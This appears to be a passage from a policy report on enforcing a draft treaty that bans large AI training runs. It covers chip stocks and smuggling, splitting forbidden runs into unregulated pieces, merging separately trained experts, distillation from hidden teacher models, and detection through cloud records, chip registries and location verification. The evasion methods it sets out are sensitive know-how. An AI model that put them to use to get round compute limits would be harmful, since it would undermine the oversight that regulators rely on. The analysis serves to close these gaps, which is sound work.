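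A ban would outlaw the way decentralized training projects now gather chips. Covenant-72B's developers recruited openly and paid through a public blockchain, and Pluralis published a live dashboard showing how many machines were taking part and where they were. Advertising for help with a forbidden run would alert the police, but without advertising, a network would have trouble finding strangers with spare chips. Paying them would also be harder, since few people would accept a share in the model, as Long proposes, if nobody could legally sell or use it.

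The networks also have operators whom a government could order to stop. Pluralis controlled admission through a single service, the Authorizer, which kept a record of contributors' accounts and issued credentials that expired unless it renewed them. Avraham and colleagues built it to keep out faulty and malicious machines, which any network open to strangers has to do somehow.

Consumer hardware is the remaining worry, because the draft agreement would not require the owner of one gaming card to register. If the Pluralis network had been ten times as fast, it would have reached the Strict Threshold in four or five months. Ten times as many contributors is conceivable, given how many people Pluralis turned away, but those people were volunteering for a legal project. An open network of that size would probably survive only in a country whose government tolerated it.

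### The world's stock of AI chips

Companies and states can buy chips or use those they already have instead of recruiting strangers, so for them it matters how many chips exist and how many the authorities can account for.

Epoch AI's December analysis put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, gives a similar total of more than 15 million. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025.

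The stock of AI chips has kept growing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, and in the third quarter Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone. If the stock tripled to 21.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 14 million of that was new. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 35 million, for a rough total above 50 million by the end of the year.

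An evader who needs 100 H100-equivalents therefore has to obtain one part in 500,000 of the world's supply. Most of that supply is easy to find, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But everyone else owned about 6 million H100-equivalents.

The growing concentration of chips helps less than it seems to because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If governments accounted for 99.9% of 50 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 50,000 would be enough for 500 runs at the Strict Threshold, each using 100.

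### Locating and consolidating the chips

The draft agreement would bring nearly all AI chips into declared facilities. Owners would still own their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centers would stay where they are and be monitored. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

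Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the Strict Threshold | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Each deadline falls just before a cluster of exactly that size could finish a forbidden run. Clusters between two of these sizes are less well covered. Without any distributed training, a cluster of 90 H100-equivalents could finish in about 130 days, or in less than two years at Marin's slower pace, yet the authorities might take the full two years to find it. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The two-year figure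 is more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect that finding 10,000 chips in one place would be fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

To find small clusters, authorities would start with mandatory reporting and several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 or more chips within a country, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. For those, they consider it more useful to monitor the black market, run sting operations, and pay people to hand over their chips. Governments could buy working chips, subsidize electricity for owners who move theirs to a monitored site, and buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

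A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and manufacturing equipment. Under the agreement, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a declared facility. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips already sold, and wants governments to start preparing before any ban by keeping production concentrated and steering small buyers toward cloud services.

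The stock of AI chips grows so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Governments that had tracked every chip sold in 2025 and 2026 would know where nearly 90% of the estimated stock at the end of 2026 first went. The older chips would still come to about 7 million H100-equivalents.

### Companies acting in secret

A company could easily afford the few million dollars of hardware that a scattered run at the Strict Threshold requires. Getting the chips without leaving a record would be harder, and how hard depends heavily on when the company starts buying. Anyone who expected a ban could buy chips legally beforehand, in amounts too small to attract attention. MIRI expected a year or two to pass before the agreement took effect, which would give buyers plenty of warning.

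Once the agreement was in force, taking chips out of a declared facility would be harder. States would have to update their registers every 90 days, with serial numbers where possible, and give 14 days' notice before moving any registered chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not take chips off the register just by reporting them broken. New chips would go straight to declared sites. A company that had not prepared would have to rely on the black market.

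That market may already be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China in spite of US export controls. The upper end looks high compared with New York Times figures cited in *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, which put Chinese companies' total at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for a thousand runs at the Strict Threshold with 100 chips each.

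US law forbids the export of these chips, but a Chinese company may be using them openly in an ordinary data center, where the Chinese authorities could register them like any others. Smuggling is a bigger problem for trust between governments. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may be missing from the sales and financial records that would let other states trace them, so the United States would have little to compare with China's declaration.

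A secret run would also be a poor investment for most companies. The model would be illegal to sell, and customers or rivals might notice abilities that no permitted model had. The company could still use it internally, for example in research, and some developers might value the model for its own sake. A business with something to lose would have less reason to try than a group that did not care about profit.

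### Why inefficiency makes tracking more effective

Tracking can stop a run without finding every chip. It only has to leave the evader with fewer chips than the run needs, and scattering raises that number:

chips needed = target FLOP ÷ (η × FLOP that one chip performs during the run)

Rahman's figure for η, the useful share of the computation, is 0.15 for the Llama-scale run. At that value, the evader needs almost seven times as many chips as a single site would, or up to 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 1,500. Suppose the authorities have found so many chips that an evader can obtain only 2,000. That would be too few for a run spread over small nodes. It would be enough for a run at a single site, but a site that size is far above the cluster limit, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it.

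The cluster limit and chip tracking therefore support each other. The limit pushes an evader toward many small nodes, and tracking makes it hard to get enough chips to fill them. Better training methods would weaken both measures, since a higher η reduces the number of chips needed.

This effect is small at the Strict Threshold. Rahman's two-node run has an η of 0.80, so it needs only a quarter more chips than a single site would. To prevent such a run, tracking would have to keep every evader below about 100 H100-equivalents, which is unlikely to work everywhere because there are too many loose chips. Keeping each evader below several thousand would be enough to prevent the Llama-scale run. Consolidation could plausibly keep a company below that level, since the company would have to obtain the chips without its own government noticing.

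### States

The plan relies on each state to search its own territory, using its own police, company records and reporting laws. These tools are little use against a government that is hiding chips itself, because that government controls them. Scher and colleagues name covert projects by member states as one of the two main threats to the agreement, along with states that never join.

A state could also operate on a larger scale than a company, because it can pay for thousands of chips and controls land and buildings that outsiders cannot easily enter. It could use fewer, larger sites, which would reduce the computation lost to distributing the run. If intelligence agencies can reliably find only sites of about 10,000 chips or more, a state might not need to distribute a run at the Strict Threshold, because 1,000 chips in one place could finish it in 12 days.

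Military data centers are the most awkward case among members. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to include them in any tracking scheme, and that some may stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Even a state that uses its military chips only for permitted work has to convince its rivals of that, and they may not believe it without access that armies are reluctant to grant. Barnett takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear weapons sites despite deep distrust.

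Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so inspectors could compare the chips a state declares with manufacturers' records of what they sold it. This works best for chips from foreign suppliers, and would reveal much less about a state that makes its own, as China does, unless inspectors had monitored the factories from the start.

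States outside the agreement could run ordinary data centers without hiding them or losing efficiency, and could also shelter the open networks that members had banned. Barnett observes that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising quickly, although most of the world's supply is in American data centers. He thinks members could handle a few holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked hardware in such countries would make the agreement unworkable.

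The coalition could exert the most pressure by restricting new chips, because its intended leaders, the United States and China, could together cut off most of the supply. A country would still have the chips it imported before the agreement. Customs data give a rough idea of how many, and in October 2026 Epoch AI released a tool that uses them to estimate each country's share, but the data leave out smuggled chips. If a country that already had enough chips ignored sanctions, the draft agreement would let members take further steps to disrupt its work. Chip tracking cannot settle whether they would use force over a run that needs only a hundred chips, because that is a political question.

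## Whether many permitted runs can be combined into one forbidden model

A developer has no need to hide chips if every run is legal. Under the draft agreement, a run below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and a hundred runs just under that size total about 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. How the developer combines the runs determines whether the result is as good as a model trained in a single run of 10^24 FLOP. The developer can do the runs one after another, or do them in parallel and merge the resulting models. The developer can also start from a strong existing model or train on another model's outputs.

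### One run after another

Splitting a run in sequence costs nothing, because a training run is already a long series of small steps. Developers routinely save a model partway through and restart from the saved copy, for example after a hardware failure. Take the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier, which learns from 2.4 trillion tokens. A developer could stop after the first 24 billion:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^9) ≈ 10^22 FLOP

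The next run loads the saved parameters and continues with the next 24 billion tokens. After a hundred runs, the model has been trained on all 2.4 trillion tokens and the chips have performed 100 × 10^22 = 10^24 FLOP. If each run also saves the optimizer's internal state for the next run and keeps to the same schedule, the final model is the same one a single run would have produced. Participants in the Teutonic contest already work similarly, each starting from the best model so far.

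A chain of runs saves no time, because each run has to wait for the one before. Sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days for each run and two years for a hundred, as long as for one large run with the same total compute. Spreading the runs across a hundred such clusters would not make the chain faster. Chaining runs matters more in a declared data center, where 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish each run in under three hours and the whole chain in 12 days. Inspectors monitoring those chips would probably notice, but the operator could argue that none of the runs needed their approval.

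The usual way of measuring training would support the operator. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates normally cover only the final pre-training run, which would put this model at 10^22 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found a similar gap in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Further training would apparently have counted only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have stopped just short of that figure and then resumed.

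The only defense is to add up the computation used in every run that trained the final parameters. Even this total can understate what the developer gained, because the developer can start the chain with a small model and enlarge it later by adding untrained parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which growing a model this way took 20 to 76% less computation than training the large model from scratch. With a 50% reduction, a grown model that used 10^24 FLOP would match a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

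### Separate runs merged at the end

Parallel runs are much faster than sequential ones. A hundred unregistered clusters could each finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, without exchanging data until the end. The developer would then need to turn a hundred small models into one good one.

The simplest way to combine separately trained models is to average their parameters, but this works only if the models share a starting point. For example, suppose a network with two internal units must calculate x − y for two positive numbers. In one trained copy, unit 1 passes on x, unit 2 passes on y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In another copy, which started from different random numbers, the units have swapped roles, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both copies are correct, but when their parameters are averaged, each unit passes on (x + y) ÷ 2 and the output weights of +1 and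 −1 average to zero, so the combined network always outputs zero.

Large models that start from different random numbers have the same problem in billions of places. When models are instead trained from copies of one trained model, often called the seed, their parameters mostly keep the roles they had in the seed, so averaging the models can work until they drift too far apart. Low-communication training limits the drift by averaging every few dozen or few hundred steps, while models merged only once drift for the entire run.

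Researchers have therefore looked for ways to join models without averaging all their parameters. Most of these methods use a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses which experts handle each token. In Branch-Train-MiX, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, copies of a seed model train separately on different subjects. Their main processing blocks then become the experts of a single model, and the method averages the remaining parameters. The merged model needs further training on everyone's combined data, which would count as another run under a ban.

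In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed the need for that joint training so that organizations such as hospitals could contribute to a model without handing over their data. They trained a seed with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each contributor takes a copy, freezes it, and adds one new expert beside the original block in each layer, then trains only the new expert and its router entry on 50 billion tokens. Because every expert has learned to work with the same frozen model, the experts can also work with one another. Merging them only requires placing them in one model and joining their router entries, although a little extra router training on public text improves the result.

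By the usual formula, training the seed took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would require approval under the draft agreement, while each contributor's run took about 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and would not require it. The table shows average scores on 24 tests for a version with four experts, which cover general text, mathematics, educational text and computer code.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seed alone | 36.9 |
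| Best single-subject model (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Plain average of the separate models' parameters | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with the final training on public text only | 40.0 |
| Separate models with their outputs averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the frozen partner during training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Experts trained together, same computation | 46.3 |
| Experts trained together, twice the computation | 51.5 |

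FlexOlmo did slightly better than a model trained jointly with the same amount of computation. The difference is small given that the tests had only 100 questions per task, and the jointly trained model saw half as much data, because training all the experts together takes about twice as much computation per token. Still, training the experts separately seems to have reduced performance very little, if at all.

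An evader could not count on the same result. About four fifths of the computation in this test went into the seed, before the runs separated, so the comparison covers only the last fifth. For an evader who split 10^24 FLOP into pieces of 10^22 to hide every piece from inspectors, the shared seed would be 1% of the total.

### Whether a hundred merged runs equal one run a hundred times larger

Adding experts broadens a model more than it improves it. Shi and colleagues also built a version with eight experts, adding ones for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. On the eight categories of tests they gave both versions, the average was 47.8 with four experts and 47.4 with eight, although the second round used more questions per task. The new experts did help with their own subjects. For example, the score for writing poems was 62.2, compared with 47.8 for the seed. Performance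 on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, leveled off once four experts handled each token.

Using more computation in a single run improves a model at nearly everything, because it can use what it learned from one text when it learns from the next. Separately trained experts can build on the seed but not on one another. For example, a hundred experts might each be trained with 10^22 FLOP from a seed that also took 10^22. If four experts handle each token, the output for that token draws on the seed run and four expert runs, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimate is crude, and FlexOlmo merged only eight experts, but it suggests that such a model would be much weaker than one trained with 10^24 FLOP in a single run.

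The developer could improve the result by repeatedly merging the models and branching again from the merged version. The more often the developer does this, the closer the procedure comes to low-communication training, with the efficiency losses described earlier. Frequent merging also makes it harder to claim that the runs were separate, because the clusters would regularly be exchanging parameters to train one model.

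### Further training of models that already exist

The weak seed is a problem only for a developer who starts from scratch, because anyone can download older models trained with more computation than the Strict Threshold allows. Shi and colleagues tried their method on a stronger seed, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and added one expert for mathematics and one for code. The merged model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model trained from the same starting point with equal computation. Training the experts separately therefore did not lower the score, though the merged model needs two and a half times as much computation to run as the ordinary one.

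The draft agreement addresses this danger with a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which covers all further training of older models. For Llama 3.1-405B, 10^23 FLOP is about 0.3% of the original training computation and is enough to train on about 41 billion more tokens. But if the limit applies to each run separately, ten runs at the limit would add 10^24 FLOP to a model originally trained with 38 times that amount.

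Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much further training it takes to make a model better in general. They used the Chinchilla scaling law and looked for a 2% drop in loss, the smallest they considered statistically reliable:

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer therefore needs about 14.4% more computation. One recommendation is to count further training toward a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original, "in one instance or in the aggregate". For DeepSeek-V3, 15% is about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could reach with five runs at the draft's post-training limit, or with 45 runs too small to need approval. Llama 3.1-405B would require 57 runs at the limit or 570 of the smaller runs. A cumulative limit of 10^23 FLOP would keep further training below 15% for both models.

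The 15% rule suits a reporting law better than a ban, because training on a narrow subject can achieve a lot with less computation. Shi and colleagues trained a copy of their first seed on mathematics, using about 5% as much computation as the seed had taken, and its score on two mathematics tests rose from 8.1 to 50.4. Neither the 15% rule nor the draft's limit would have covered that run.

Narrow training weakens a model's other abilities, however. The mathematics model fell from 58.8 to 46.3 on a group of tests that ask for written answers. A copy trained on code improved from 1.0 to 22.4 at programming, but its average over all the tests fell from 36.9 to 27.5. A chain of specialized runs would erase earlier abilities unless the developer kept mixing in general text or trained each specialty as a separate expert. Continuing general training would avoid most of this loss, but would require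 the much larger amounts of computation that Pistillo and Villalobos calculated.

### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student reuses none of the teacher's parameters, so the two can differ in size and starting point. A developer could use a hundred small models as joint teachers and so avoid the problem with averaging. Training the student would still require computation, and the student could learn little beyond what its teachers had collectively learned. A hundred teachers trained with 10^22 FLOP each would probably have learned mostly the same things.

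A single strong teacher model is more useful. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that distillation and related techniques can cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten, but they base that figure on a mix of studies. Some compared the sizes of student and teacher rather than the computation needed to train equally good models with and without a teacher. In another, a reinforcement learning agent with expert teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In the most direct comparison they present, the best distilled language models needed 60% less computation than undistilled ones, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Most of this evidence comes from small models and dates from 2024 or earlier.

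Even the smaller saving matters for a ban. A student trained from scratch is a new model, so the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to it instead of the post-training limit of 10^23. A developer could use ten times as much compute to train a student of Llama 3.1-405B as to train Llama itself further. Inspectors would review the training data only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and could refuse permission for those runs.

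Distillation could also help someone profit from an illegal model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student trained below it. Under a ban, this would weaken one of the main deterrents to a secret run, the company's inability to sell the result. The student's own training run would be legal, and buyers would have no reason to suspect where its abilities came from.

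### How existing rules add up computation

The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for these cases. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative computation, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

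| How the computation adds up | Draft agreement | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| One run after another | No rule for adding runs together | All runs by or for the same developer count |
| Separate runs merged | No rule for merged models | The training of every merged model counts |
| Further training of an existing model | Up to 10^23 FLOP per run | A new developer takes on duties above a third of the original computation |
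| Distillation | The teacher's computation does not count | Producing non-public training data counts, but training the teacher does not |

The one-third rule also leaves a gap. It applies when someone other than the original developer modifies a model, and it compares the new training with the computation used to train the model that person started from. Suppose eight unconnected developers improve a model in turn, each adding just under a third of the total so far. The total grows by a factor of about (4 ÷ 3)^8, or roughly ten, yet none of the eight meets the criterion. The European Commission treats the one-third figure as indicative and notes that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. In Europe such a chain would mostly result in missing paperwork, but a similar gap in a ban would allow developers to produce a forbidden model.

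The rule for distillation counts only the smaller part of the computation. Producing 100 billion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter teacher takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

The student's developer must include this computation, even for outputs the developer later discards. But it is only about 0.2% of the computation used to train the teacher.

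Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and include large searches for the best training settings. Such a search consists of many trial runs, so they evidently meant some groups of runs to count as one. The first article of their draft also commits states not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. A government could use either provision against a developer who deliberately split a run. The developer could reply that the draft explicitly allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, and that averaging finished models is not optimization.

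MIRI describes the thresholds as a gamble, partly because they assume that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP, even using forbidden new methods. If unsupervised runs can build on one another, that assumption has to hold for much more compute. MIRI acknowledges that the counting rules need more work and refers readers to Pistillo and Villalobos.

### What a definition can close and what needs records

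Negotiators could close most of the legal gap by defining a model's training computation as the sum of every run in its ancestry, with each run counted once. The ancestry would include any model whose parameters the new model started from or contains. The second run in a chain would then bring the total to 2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. Merging a hundred experts of 10^22 FLOP each on a shared seed that also took 10^22 FLOP would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP and break the ban. If runs could be counted more than once, the seed would add another 10^22 FLOP for every expert.

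If the compute total for an older model such as Llama 3.1-405B included its original training, any further training would be illegal, although the draft is meant to allow some. For these models, the limit of 10^23 FLOP should therefore apply to the total training done since the agreement took effect, no matter how many people carried it out.

A rule of this kind relies on records, because nobody can tell from a model's parameters how many operations were used to train it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Someone who downloads one of these may not know how many people have already trained it. Developers would have to publish a model's training history along with its parameters, and everyone who built on the model would have to add to that history. This requirement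 would also apply to small developers whom the draft otherwise leaves alone.

Inspectors could check part of such a record. An expert trained by the FlexOlmo method shares its frozen layers with the seed, so comparing the two files would reveal the connection. But a determined evader could probably disguise a model's ancestry, and even proving the connection wouldn't establish how much computation was used afterward. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation. This could expose an undisclosed ancestor or teacher model, though a developer with better data would also attract suspicion.

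Distillation is the only route that a better definition cannot close. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the rules to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. That is manageable with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no known model had passed when they wrote. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would ban training new models on the outputs of the older models that the draft allows people to use. Alternatively, they suggest lowering the threshold for students in proportion to the computation that distillation saves. A tenfold saving would lower it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have to know which models had a teacher.

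Inspectors could find out whether a model was trained on another model's outputs only from records of its training data, and these have limits too. The European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer can therefore train a student model on a teacher's outputs without knowing it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting computation by default and listing exceptions, since developers have an incentive to design around any precise definition. Under a ban, that approach would work for inherited parameters, but the exceptions for inherited outputs would have to be so wide that inspectors would depend on finding the illegal teacher itself.

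## Whether a scattered run can be found

A scattered run leaves traces with internet providers, in sales records, and in the memories of the people who set it up. If the developer rents chips, it also leaves traces with cloud companies. Seferis and Fist studied what cloud companies could see and concluded that detection is likely feasible. Rahman considered an evader who owns the chips and found that watching internet traffic would be nearly useless, but that chip registries, rewards for informants and short-notice inspections would help. These conclusions are compatible because a cloud company knows far more about what its own chips are doing than an internet provider does.

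### Adding up jobs in cloud records

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies matter, that these companies identify their customers and share reports of large jobs, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Their procedure also requires each company to record basic facts about every job, such as the chips and hours reserved, the bandwidth between machines, and the data going in and out, without reading the customer's code.

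Cloud companies already collect most of this data, according to Seferis and Fist, but so far they share little of it. Seferis and Fist consider the lack of sharing mainly a political problem, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common system.

The first step is to decide which jobs might be training. The company counts a job as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise it compares the job with three limits, on total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because several jobs may be parts of one training run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

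The second step combines a customer's flagged jobs. For every period in which the customer was active, the procedure totals the compute of consecutive jobs, of simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data, and of combinations of the two. An inspector investigates the customer if any total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the jobs together run fast enough to reach it within three to four years. For example, five consecutive jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would each be legal under a limit of 10^26, but their total of 1.5 × 10^26 would trigger an inspection.

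Splitting a run into consecutive jobs therefore does not help the developer, even if different companies host the jobs. But the procedure examines one customer at a time, so it works only if identity checks reveal when two accounts have the same owner.

Jobs that run in parallel are harder to connect. Seferis and Fist argue that a large run would still exchange a lot of data at regular intervals even after a thousandfold cut in communication, while a normal training job exchanges no data with the outside world. Covenant-72B has since cut the data each node sends by a factor of about 4,400. Its nodes still sent about 2 gigabytes roughly every 20 minutes, which a cloud company could notice if it set its threshold low enough.

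Seferis and Fist concede that the method fails if parallel jobs can train with almost no communication, because nothing in the records then links them. Their example is a mixture of experts whose parts are trained independently and combined at the end. When they wrote, nobody had shown that this worked for leading models. FlexOlmo later showed that it can work with a 7-billion-parameter seed, although a hundred small experts would probably make a much weaker model than one large run. Detection would be harder still if each job could be a hundredth the size of the whole. In that case, Seferis and Fist think governments may need hardware that can prove what it has computed.

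Their paper argues for the procedure but does not test it on real or simulated cloud records. They note that the published records of cloud jobs look little like the training of a leading model. Ansari describes the closest evidence, a set of classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in those data had no reason to mislead anyone, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who do. The classifiers also become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

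### The same procedure at a lower threshold

Seferis and Fist designed their procedure for limits of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The draft agreement's Strict Threshold is 10^24, and lowering the procedure's limits to match changes who gets flagged. The speed that would reach the threshold in three years is:

10^24 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Eleven H100s are that fast, so under the procedure as Seferis and Fist wrote it, a customer who rented eleven for a single day would qualify for inspection. The limit for flagging a single job, still a hundredth of the legal threshold, would fall to 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 reaches in about 117 days.

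Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can pay for a leading model, so inspectors would have few customers to visit. But many universities and small firms can afford to rent a dozen chips, and many more than ten companies can supply them. The draft agreement would partly make up for this, because nearly all rented chips would be in declared facilities, where inspectors could ask for more than billing records.

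Cloud records contain no information about privately owned chips, which make up most of the nodes that the draft agreement would leave unregistered.

### What internet providers can see

Almost all internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider can see how much data a customer sends and where it goes, but not what it contains. Rahman calculates that nodes within the cluster limit could carry out a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second each. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, and the Chinese averages are 207 and 47. A node would therefore use no more bandwidth than a busy household might. A determined operator could also disguise the traffic. Rahman wants more research on detection but thinks evaders have the advantage.

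A machine that sends two gigabytes every 20 minutes looks suspicious to a cloud company that knows it is full of AI chips, but an internet provider could mistake the traffic for a family backing up its videos.

Electricity use and heat are even less useful for finding a scattered run. Rahman considers nodes below the cluster limit too small to find by either. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, even at a large site, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

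### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates each countermeasure separately against private actors and against states. The ratings are his own judgments and assume that governments have put the measure into effect.

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
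| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends all of these except traffic monitoring.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip registry records who owns each chip and when chips are transferred or scrapped. Rahman rates it highly because a scattered run needs more chips than a run at one site, so an evader has to keep more chips out of the registry. But a registry only contains what owners report, so someone has to check that the chips are where the owners say they are.

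Location verification does this remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = (speed of light × reply time) ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server (300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2). Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the main weakness is that the result is reliable only if the secret key stays inside the chip. The paper considers it an advantage that the chip may reveal only its general location, because this preserves some of the owner's privacy.

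That lack of precision is a drawback for a ban on scattered runs. Even a reply within one millisecond only places a chip within a radius of 150 kilometers. That can often show that the chip has left the country it was sold to, but not that it has moved from a declared facility to a building across town. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech alternative could detect such a move. Inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

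Rahman points out that a large number of chips going silent would itself alert the authorities. A small number might be mistaken for ordinary hardware failures. Meta had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, 50 million chips would have a thousand failures an hour. If one failure in a hundred silenced a chip permanently, hardware failures would silence 32 chips, enough for Rahman's two-node run, about every three hours.

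A proposal called offline licensing would go further than tracking. A chip would work only while it held a license that the authority must keep renewing, so a chip that disappeared would soon stop working. Another proposal, "fixed set", would limit a chip's high-bandwidth connections to an approved group of other chips. Rahman says this would block the communication that scattered runs depend on. That is doubtful, because low-communication training is designed for slow connections, and a limit on fast ones might not affect it.

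These mechanisms don't exist on today's chips, and Rahman says owners can't add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware (its built-in software). Chips without it would stay untracked until they wear out or become obsolete, and an evader could combine them with newer ones. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024 and thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites a later assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

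To get chips outside such a system, a private evader would have to smuggle or manufacture them in large numbers. A state could do both more easily, which fits Rahman's lower rating against states.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can show where its chips are. Nvidia said when it introduced the software in December 2025 that it had no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025), so the software can't disable a chip as licensing would. It has been free since May 2026 to data center customers with chips of the H100's generation or later, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

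Nvidia announced a larger export-control program on November 30, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). The company will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use the software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the US government could use the data for audits.

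Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.

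On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called the endorsement significant, and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The measures are not yet law. One advocate told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that the chance of at least a couple of them passing was as high as 65%.

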